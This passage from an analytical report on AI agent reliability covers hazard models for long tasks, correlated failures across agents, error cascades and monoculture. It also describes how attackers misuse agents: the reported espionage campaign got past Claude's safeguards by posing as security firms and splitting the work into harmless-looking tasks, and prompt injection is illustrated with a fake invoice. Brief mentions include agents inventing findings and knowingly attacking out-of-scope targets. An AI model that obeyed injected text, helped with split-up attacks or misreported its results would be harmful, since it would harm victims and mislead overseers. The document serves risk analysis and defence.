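If *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard falls over the course of the task if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Every AI model in the reanalysis had an estimated *k* below 1, with values clustered around 0.6. The estimate for humans was 0.37. At the same 50% horizon, humans would therefore do better than the AI models on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

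For Opus 4.5, a *k* of 0.6 predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, and the human value of *k* predicts 13 or 14 minutes. The measured horizon of 27 minutes is between the two. Before he saw the fit, Ord was "quite sure" that the model would have a more human-like *k*, but its *k* was close to that of the other agents. He was puzzled, and suggested that the data for any single model might be too noisy to explain.

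The choice of curve matters most where high reliability is needed. With a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a *k* of 0.6 gives about 15 seconds. In the reanalysis, the Weibull and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and the METR paper says its data cannot support confident estimates even at 95%. These curves therefore offer almost no guidance for an agent that is supposed to fail only once in ten thousand tasks.

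The curve can also suggest a falling hazard where there is none, as Ord had noted in a footnote in 2025, because it compares different tasks and some are much harder per minute than others. For example, an invented agent faces two kinds of task in equal numbers at every length, with a half-life of 30 minutes on one kind and 20 hours on the other. Its hazard never changes during any task, yet its overall 50% horizon is just under two hours and its 80% horizon is about 21 minutes, compared with the 38 minutes that a single half-life would predict.

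Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that whenever the 80% horizon on METR's type of curve is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, the curve could equally come from tasks that each have a constant hazard or from tasks whose hazard rises as they go on. The ratio is below a quarter for both Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. Ord's revised conclusion may still be right, but the shape of the curve cannot establish it.

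Zhao instead compares repeated runs of the same task. With a constant hazard, the chance that two separate runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. If the hazard falls during a task, the single task with the same chance of success is more than twice as long, and if the hazard rises, it is less than twice as long. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's public data. In the older release, runs launched at different times suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models. The evidence was weaker in the newer release. Runs suggested a rising hazard for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in the same way, but when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the results did not suggest a rising hazard for any of the ten leading models.

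This is a single-author preprint, and Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the derivation, which the author then checked. The result also depends on assumptions that the data cannot test. One is that a four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task that continues for two more hours. Without that assumption, the result could mean only that long tasks are harder for agents than the time humans need for them suggests. Settling this would require stopping the same task at several lengths and running each version many times.

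### Newer measurements and real work

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In 2025, when the doubling time was seven months, Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same calculation gives just under two years, but it assumes a constant hazard rate, an assumption Ord has since dropped.

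These horizons are long, but the estimates are imprecise. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR moved to a new set in January 2026, its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11% and its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The November update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

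Agents do worse on everyday work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. The author Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's real-world 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. METR's tasks are suited to automatic scoring, and its 2025 paper reported that agents struggle when they get no clear feedback or have to seek out information.

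OpenAI's figures can also be used to roughly test Ord's rule that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Squaring 46% gives 21%, but OpenAI reports 35%. For March, squaring 23% gives 5%, compared with a reported 13%. The agents therefore succeed at longer tasks more often than a single half-life would predict. This is probably partly because some kinds of work are easier than others, since the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

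### Do earlier errors cause later ones?

None of these curves can show whether an agent's mistakes make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this directly with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so a model could fail only by carrying it out badly. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

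In one experiment, open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families had to keep a running total over many turns. Nearly all of them got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so this decline was not just the result of old errors carrying forward.

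Sinha and colleagues thought the models might be coping badly with long inputs or imitating their own earlier errors. To separate the two effects, they rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong. With a perfect history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. But accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. It may arise because language models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

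Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also did worse as the researchers added mistakes to the history.

By contrast, Qwen3's "thinking" versions, which are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer, were no less accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Thinking models could also do far more in a single turn. A separate test measured the longest list of numbers each model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made roughly one error in 9,750 additions.

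This is good news, since today's leading agents are thinking models, but it doesn't settle how they behave in longer and messier work. The Qwen3 models seem to have avoided the problem partly by not referring back to their earlier answers. That works for a running total, where only the latest number matters, but an agent halfway through a software project has to rely on what it has already done. Claude Mythos 5's own record did seem to affect its judgement in the incident Anthropic investigated, since fresh copies of the model recognised signs of a real system far more often than the original had. This effect is different from copying arithmetic errors, but in both cases the agent reasons worse in the middle of its own task than it could from outside.

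Sinha and colleagues also looked at failures that other researchers had recorded on more realistic tests. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They warn that deciding which steps in such records were wrong is subjective.

Their attempted remedies show why *r* in the repair formula is hard to raise. When they told models to recheck the whole history before each turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first, then collapsed sooner because the checking filled their context windows. Qwen3's thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, but that is possible only when the task doesn't depend on earlier ones.

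### Are long-task failures random?

An agent that fails because it slipped somewhere may fail differently each time, while one with a misaligned goal might be expected to go wrong in the same direction repeatedly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask what the failures of more capable systems will look like. They ran each model on the same problem many times and divided its error in two:

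Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. The researchers defined "incoherence" as variance divided by total error. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100, so its incoherence is 1.

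The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on multiple-choice science and general knowledge questions, on software repairs from the benchmark SWE-Bench, and on questions designed to reveal unsafe tendencies. They also trained small models to imitate, step by step, an algorithm that searches for the minimum of a function. In every setting, the longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. The effect was especially strong when a model spontaneously thought for longer than it usually did on a problem. Variance made up a smaller share of larger models' error on easy questions, but on hard ones its share either stayed the same or grew with model size.

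Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. If they are right, a larger share of catastrophic risk would remain even if the problem of misaligned goals were completely solved.

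The LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's measure does not match what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. The measure is the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency, regardless of how large the error is. A model that is almost never wrong could score close to 1 if its few tiny errors were scattered, and it might still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. A broken model that always gives the same answer scores 0. The post also argues that a small model can be consistently wrong because it lacks ability, so its consistency is not evidence of what it is trying to do. Finally, it disputes the paper's emphasis on model size, because larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments.

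One of the researchers agreed with some of these points in a reply. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team had measured, accepted that parts of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, and promised a revision. The critique does not dispute that a paper could honestly report the finding about task length.

The result is useful as a measure of repeatability, but it does not separate misaligned goals from mistakes. A well-intentioned agent that has misunderstood how a database works will delete the wrong table every time, which counts as bias, while an agent with a misaligned goal might try a different route on each attempt, which counts as variance. The measure is more useful for choosing remedies. If failures are scattered, running the task several times and combining the answers will remove many of them, and Hägele and colleagues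 confirmed that this works. They add that it may be impractical when actions are irreversible, since combining the results of several runs cannot undo a deletion. It also does little against an error that every run repeats, and the same error may then appear across a whole fleet of agents.

Repeated errors seem to be common. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data, which grouped runs by agent and task. In 83% of the groups, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. Often, then, an agent either can or cannot do a task, and trying again does not change the outcome.

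### From failed tasks to severe harm

Failed tasks are usually harmless. Most failures in METR's tests are programs that do not work, which only waste some computing time. The formula (1 − *q*)ⁿ treats an agent that gives up and reports the problem the same as one that destroys a database. Estimating harm also requires knowing how often people miss a failure and how often a missed failure does serious damage.

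Here is an example with entirely invented numbers. A fleet of well-intentioned agents carries out a million tasks a day.

- 1% of the tasks fail, which is 10,000 a day.
- 1% of those failures go unnoticed, which leaves 100 a day.
- One in 10,000 unnoticed failures is severe, which is 0.01 a day.

That comes to about 3.7 severe events a year. Each task has only a one in 100 million chance of causing one, but if the events are independent, the chance of a year without any is under 3%.

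This calculation includes no misaligned goals, so the motive-times-opportunity model would put the fleet's risk at zero. But the risk depends heavily on how much latitude the agents have. Almost none of their unnoticed failures will be severe if they can only write drafts, but more will be if they can change live systems. If people also stop reviewing the results and miss 10% of failures instead of 1%, the fleet has about 37 severe events a year. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of every task would raise the failure rate from 1% to almost 2% and nearly double the number of severe events.

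Good goals still reduce the risk, because a well-intentioned agent causes severe harm only by accident and will report any failure it recognises. An agent that wanted to cause harm would choose the most damaging actions and try to hide them, so far more of its failures would be both severe and unnoticed. More capable agents should also fail less often, but if their owners gave them ten times as many tasks, a tenfold drop in the failure rate would leave the total number of failures unchanged.

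The calculation leaves out harm from tasks that appear to succeed, such as a data migration that moves every record correctly but leaves the records open to the public. It also treats failures as independent, but errors shared between agents could cause many failures at once. The failures it counts as "severe" are not necessarily catastrophic.

The hardest number to estimate is the share of unnoticed failures that are severe. To be 95% confident that this share is below one in 10,000, an operator would need to examine about 30,000 unnoticed failures and find no severe case. The operator would first have to find these failures, which everyone had missed, and this fleet would take 300 days to produce that many.

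## How many agents can fail together

The fleet in the last example had about 3.7 severe events a year, assuming its agents fail independently. Suppose instead that all the agents run on the same model and that flaws in the model cause their severe failures. The long-run average could still be 3.7 a year, but the failures might come 37 at a time, on one day each decade. An operator could then watch the fleet for nine years without seeing a severe failure.

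### Common causes, cascades and coordination failures

In a common-cause failure, several systems fail together because they share a flaw. If a thousand hospitals use prescribing agents built on the same language model, and that model confuses two drugs with similar names, all thousand agents can order the wrong drug even if they never communicate. A flaw in a popular model could affect a great many people. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week.

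In the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, many computers failed from a single cause, though no AI agents were involved. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to its software on Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Each computer crashed because it had received the same bad file, not because another computer had infected it.

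In a cascade, one system's failure causes failures in others that depend on it. Suppose one hospital agent misreads a supplier's notice and records a drug as discontinued. A purchasing agent reads the record and orders a substitute, and a third agent, which plans treatments, treats the order as confirmation that the drug is discontinued. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes several ways errors spread like this: agents use each other's outputs as premises, repeated claims look better supported than they are, and agents store unverified claims that they or others later reuse.

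In a coordination failure, each agent acts sensibly by itself but their actions combine badly. For example, the agents managing many companies' cash might all read the same mildly worrying news about a bank. Moving the money is prudent for each company, but if every agent does it on the same morning, they cause a bank run that none of the companies wanted.

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 arose from interactions between trading programs and didn't require any of them to malfunction. According to the US regulators' report, an investment firm used an automated program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock index futures at a pace tied to trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points. A five-second pause in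 futures trading helped to stop the fall, and the index recovered most of the loss within minutes. Researchers still dispute how much the selling program contributed to the crash.

Agents built on similar models may be especially prone to coordination failures because they tend to make the same choice. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues used games where players sometimes earned more by choosing differently from each other. In those cases, human players varied their choices, but language models' choices stayed as similar as before. In the paper's own simulated freight market, the AI agents' choices were extremely similar on the first day. Whether they stayed similar depended on the market's institutions, so good rules may reduce the similarity.

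### Average reliability and the worst day

Suppose each of the thousand hospital agents fails on one day in a thousand. Together, the hospitals will average one failure a day, whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, a day with more than ten failures should occur about once in 270,000 years. But if every failure has the same cause, the hospitals will typically go years without a failure and then have a thousand on one day.

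There are many cases between these extremes. For *N* agents that each fail with probability *p*, the average number of failures is *Np*, while the variance, which measures how widely the daily number swings around that average, is

*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures, from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (complete correlation). In the hospital example, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 1 failure when ρ is 0, about 10 when ρ is 0.1, and about 32 when ρ is 1. Each agent's failure rate is the same in all three cases, so testing agents one at a time cannot show which case applies.

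The swings matter because harm often grows faster than the number of failures. When one hospital's agent fails, pharmacists can correct the agent's orders by hand and nearby hospitals can take some of the hospital's patients. If all thousand agents fail on the same day, no unaffected hospitals are left to help.

### The beta-factor model

The usual protection against a failure is another system that can catch it. Suppose three AI agents check every change to a bank's payment software, and each misses 1% of the errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.01³, or one in a million.

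Now suppose that a tenth of each agent's misses have a cause that affects all three agents, such as a gap in their shared training data. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor, β. Karl Fleming introduced it in the 1970s for backup equipment in nuclear plants. If each of *n* checkers misses an error with probability *q*, the chance that they all miss it is approximately

β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ

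The first term covers shared causes and the second covers separate misses that happen to coincide. For the bank, that gives 0.001 + 0.0000007, or about one in a thousand. This is a thousand times the figure for independent checkers, and nearly all of the risk comes from shared causes.

| Share of misses with a shared cause | Both of two checkers miss | All three checkers miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
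| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

When β is 10%, a third checker hardly helps, and adding more wouldn't either, because the chance of a joint miss cannot fall below β*q*. Even if only one miss in 10,000 has a shared cause, the chance that all three agents miss an error doubles to two in a million.

The bank cannot work out β from the agents' individual records, since each agent misses 1% of errors whatever β is. It would have to plant known errors and count how many get past all three agents. If the true rate of joint misses is one in a thousand, 3,000 planted errors give the bank a 95% chance of seeing at least one. However, planted errors may not resemble the real ones that all three miss. The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause always defeats all three agents, when it might defeat only two.

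### Independently written programs

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams for the same task would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs.

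Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. This was far more than chance would produce, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. In some cases different programmers had made the same logical mistake, and in others they had made different mistakes about the same difficult part of the problem.

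Redundancy still helped, since a majority vote among three programs would fail about a nineteenth as often as one program. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and two or more of a randomly chosen three failed together on about 37. If the programs had failed independently, that would have happened on only one or two. People wrote these programs, so the result doesn't transfer directly to AI agents, but it does show that programs written by different people can still fail on the same inputs.

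### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On average, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

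Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. The most striking pair was a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated relationship. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same answer on 99.87% of those.

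These percentages describe how similar two models' errors are when both err, so they don't estimate β, which depends on how often the models err together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. It tested 15 models on legal questions, and all 15 were wrong on 1.6% of them. Even if every model had been wrong half the time, independent errors would have made all 15 wrong on only about 0.003% of the questions. When several models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

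Some of this agreement probably comes from flaws in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found seven on which at least 36 of them gave the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Such questions were rare, though, and there were 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong.

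Shared errors are a particular problem when one model grades another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measures how much two models agree beyond what chance would produce given their accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. If they instead match on 91%, that is halfway from 82% to 100%, so they score 0.5. The paper's measure builds on this one, but also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each option.

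In one study, nine models judged free-text answers from 39 others to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the models being marked. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, getting 51% right compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. A judge that shares a model's misconception will mark the resulting error as correct, which also matters when AI systems check one another's safety research.

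In a separate comparison of 130 models from different developers, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If that continues, each checker could miss fewer errors, but a larger share of the errors it does miss could get past the other checkers too. The evidence comes mostly from models released by early 2025 and from multiple-choice tests. Goel and colleagues also say they have not shown that similarity causes the judges' bias.

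### Errors that pass between agents

Several experiments from 2026 deliberately introduced errors into groups of agents. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built six kinds of agent team from three Qwen models, including teams that vote, debate or pass work down a line. They gave the teams questions that require facts from several documents, and either put a factual error in the agents' shared input or gave the same error to only one agent.

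Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when the error was in the shared input, but by only about 2 to 4 points when a single agent received it. Evidently the teams could often overcome one misinformed member but had much more trouble when no member had the correct facts. The largest of the three models was the most accurate before the error was introduced, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points from a shared error.

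Yu and colleagues also measured how each agent reacted to bad input, then combined those measurements based on which agents passed work to which others. They used the result to predict which teams would be most affected, and their predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.84 with what happened (1 would be a perfect ordering). So tests of individual agents can help predict how a team will fail, provided the tester knows how the agents are connected.

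A single error spread much further in *From Spark to Fire* (2026). Xie, Zhu and colleagues planted one false claim and counted an agent as having adopted it if the agent's output repeated or relied on it. By the end, an average of between 82% and 100% of agents had adopted the claim, depending on how the team was connected.

Their model resembles the spread of a disease. In each round, an agent that has not adopted the claim may pick it up from any agent whose messages it reads, and an agent that has adopted it may drop it. Let *b* be the chance that a message carrying the claim passes it on, *d* the chance that an agent drops it, and *k* the number of other agents each one reads. In a simple network where *k* is the same for everyone, a rare claim will spread if

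*bk* > *d*

For teams without a central agent, Xie and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.37 and *d* at 0.025. If each agent read five others, *bk* would be 1.85, or 74 times *d*. These agents hardly ever dropped the claim, so cutting a few connections would barely slow its spread. Software that tracks where each claim came from and intervenes in the messages worked better, preventing the claim from taking hold in at least 89% of runs.

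This is consistent with the mild effect of a single error in the Qwen teams. Yu and colleagues measured whether the final answer was right, and an agent can repeat a false claim that doesn't affect its answer. Agents also differ in how much they can check. A false claim should be easier to reject when it conflicts with a document the agent has than when the agent has no way to look it up.

In a third experiment, *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains of two or three agents, where each agent saw all the earlier answers before writing its own. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Later agents may have removed unsupported claims while also losing some correct information.

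But the published averages suggest that the order of the models explains at least part of the fall. They are consistent with Llama-3-70B having written 250 of the 1,250 answers, which is exactly the number written by the third and last agent in each chain. Llama-3-70B's average score was also the same as the last agent's, 0.272. If it always came last, Jamshidi and colleagues cannot separate the benefit of a third look from the effect of using a different model.

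### Algorithmic monoculture

Relying on one algorithm everywhere can make decisions worse even if the algorithm never breaks down. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for a model of hiring. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm can rank them using its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The human evaluators err independently, while the algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

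In an invented example of how this can go wrong, one applicant is outstanding and the others, at least two, are all equally ordinary. A human evaluator ranks the outstanding applicant first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Each ranks her last the rest of the time.

| Who uses the algorithm | Chance that one of the firms hires her | Each firm's own chance |
|---|---|---|
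| Neither firm | 75% | 37.5% |
| One firm | 85% | 52.5% with the algorithm, 32.5% without |
| Both firms | 70% | 35% |

Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each is less likely to hire her than if neither had, because the second firm to choose relies on the same assessment as the first and repeats any mistake the algorithm made about her.

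Kleinberg and Raghavan show that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's top choice is better on average than its second choice. Second, a firm that chooses after its rival does better when the rival used a less accurate ranking. Then, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt, although both would be better off if neither used it.

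*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves that when each firm follows its own interest, the total value of the hires is still at least half the best possible total, for any number of firms and sources of advice. In the example above, the firms achieve 70 out of a possible 85, or about 82%.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a single algorithm can be at least as accurate as many separate ones if it combines all the information they would have used. On this view, the number of independent sources of information behind the decisions is what matters. The number of companies selling algorithms is a poor guide to that, because agents from different companies may have learned from much the same text. One agent that consults several independent databases may be harder to mislead than a hundred such agents.

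These results concern the average quality of many decisions, so they are only indirectly relevant to catastrophe. Losing half the value of every hire would be expensive, but it is a different kind of harm from a thousand hospitals failing on the same day. The limit of two applies only to the hiring model, which leaves out the sudden shocks that people usually fear from monoculture.

### Reasons to expect less harm

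Almost all the evidence about AI systems in this section comes from exams, planted errors and simulations. None of it documents a large group of well-intentioned, deployed agents causing severe harm through a shared flaw. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were out of scope, so the attack is not an example of an innocent error spreading. The shortage of cases is not very reassuring, because a short record would miss rare joint failures. Bengio and colleagues describe a general version of this problem, in which AI systems gain capabilities quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly.

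Using different models can also reduce accuracy. In the Colombian law test, the 15 models together did worse than the best one alone. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real CVs and job descriptions, and the best hires came when each firm used one of the newest models, even though these made more similar errors than a random mixture did. The worst hires of any arrangement that used language models came when every firm used the same randomly chosen model. In the beta-factor example, one checker that misses one error in 2,000 would be better than the bank's three agents, which jointly miss one in 1,000. An operator who adds a weak second model only for diversity may lose more accuracy than the added independence makes up for.

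The checker can also be a simple program or a person. A program that tests whether the bank's accounts still balance may be crude, but it does not depend on the text that a model learned from, and neither does a pharmacist who looks at the patient. Such checks offer some independence without replacing the best model with a worse one.

A shared model also has the advantage that its developer can correct it for everyone at once. If a thousand hospitals had written their own prescribing software, someone would have to find and fix a thousand sets of faults. For a flaw that does small amounts of damage over months, the benefit of a central fix could easily outweigh the danger of everyone using one system.

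This helps less when the damage happens quickly. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but by then millions of computers had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The faulty update had gone out through the same channel the company used to deliver fixes. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages, so that a fault should reach only some customers before someone notices it. An AI developer could release a new model in the same way, but a flaw that appears only in rare conditions could get through every stage and then affect all users on the day those conditions arise.

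## How people can cause harm through agents that mean none

The accidents in the last two sections are ones that the agent's principal would have wanted to avoid. Delegated misuse, by contrast, is harm that a person intentionally causes through an agent that has no harmful aim of its own. An agent that tries its best to do what its principal wants can still do terrible things, either because the principal wants them or because someone else has passed off an order as the principal's.

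### Orders with a hidden purpose

The simplest way to misuse a well-meaning helper is to lie about what the job is for. A person can also split the job among several helpers. A burglar could ask one assistant for an office's floor plan, another for the cleaners' hours and a third to check whether an old key still works, and none would know they were helping with a burglary.

An attacker can get help from even a careful agent by splitting a job into ordinary-looking requests that hide the overall plan. For example, companies often pay people to look for weaknesses in their networks. Suppose that of every 1,000 people who ask an agent for help with this work, 999 are honest and one is an attacker. If the attacker's request looks like the others, the chance that the agent is helping an attacker stays at one in 1,000, and a policy of refusing would turn away 999 honest customers to stop one criminal.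 If the agent could see the whole plan, and such a plan was 10,000 times more likely to come from an attacker than from an honest customer, the chance would rise to about 91%.

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and gave them to agents without information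 about the wider purpose.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from finding a weakness to exploiting it. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic bases its estimate on the pattern and pace of the requests, which reached several operations per second.

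Outside experts doubted the figure. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, who thought the campaign looked more like "advanced automation than true autonomy". She noted that people had to correct the agent's errors. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought the account was probably overstated. The Stack, a technology news site, reported security professionals' complaints that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attack that others could check. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed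 by the case that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture".

Part of the disagreement is about what the percentage measures, since an agent could do 90% of the work while people made all the important decisions. Only Anthropic has the full records, so nobody outside the company can settle the figure. But Mitrokotsa and Ajao both accepted that the attackers got past the model's safeguards by splitting up the work, which is enough to show that this kind of misuse happens, whatever the agent's true share was.

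The method seems to have spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, now uses it. In one case, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such attacks are.

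The 2025 campaign eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems because it lasted so long. This fits the example of the 1,000 customers. A developer that watches an account over days can put together evidence that no single agent has, so it may recognise an attack even when each agent has good reason to carry on.

### The confused deputy

An agent can also end up working for an attacker when its principal is innocent. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early example at a company that rented out computing time. The company had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. To record how people used the compiler, the company gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put an optional file of debugging information, and one of them gave it the name of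 the billing file. The compiler had permission to change that file, though the user did not, so it overwrote the billing records.

The compiler was acting on authority from both the company and the user, and in Hardy's words had "no way to keep them apart". He notes that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became dangerous when the company widened the compiler's permissions for an unrelated and sensible reason.

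A language-model agent has a similar problem. Suppose an agent pays a company's bills, and a thief emails it a fake supplier's invoice that tells it to use a new bank account. The agent receives the company's instructions and the email as parts of the same text, and has to work out which parts to obey. If it gets this wrong, it will pay the thief because it believes the company wants it to. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agent would stop if somebody corrected its belief, so by the test used earlier its goals are good. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) notes that agents are particularly vulnerable to manipulation at present because they give attackers more openings than a language model alone.

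Hardy's company first tried letting the compiler state which of its two authorities it was using, but this soon proved inadequate because some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred a system of "capabilities", in which a single token both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. Users would have to give the compiler the token for the file where they wanted output, so a user without access to the billing file could not send output there.

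The same idea can protect the company in the invoice example. If the agent's tokens only let it pay accounts already on file, it cannot pay the thief, however convincing the email is. But somebody has to work out in advance which permissions the job requires, and people often want an agent with wide latitude so that they don't have to do this. Permissions also can't prevent an agent from causing harm through actions it is allowed to take. For example, an agent that may write to any customer can still send one customer's details to another.

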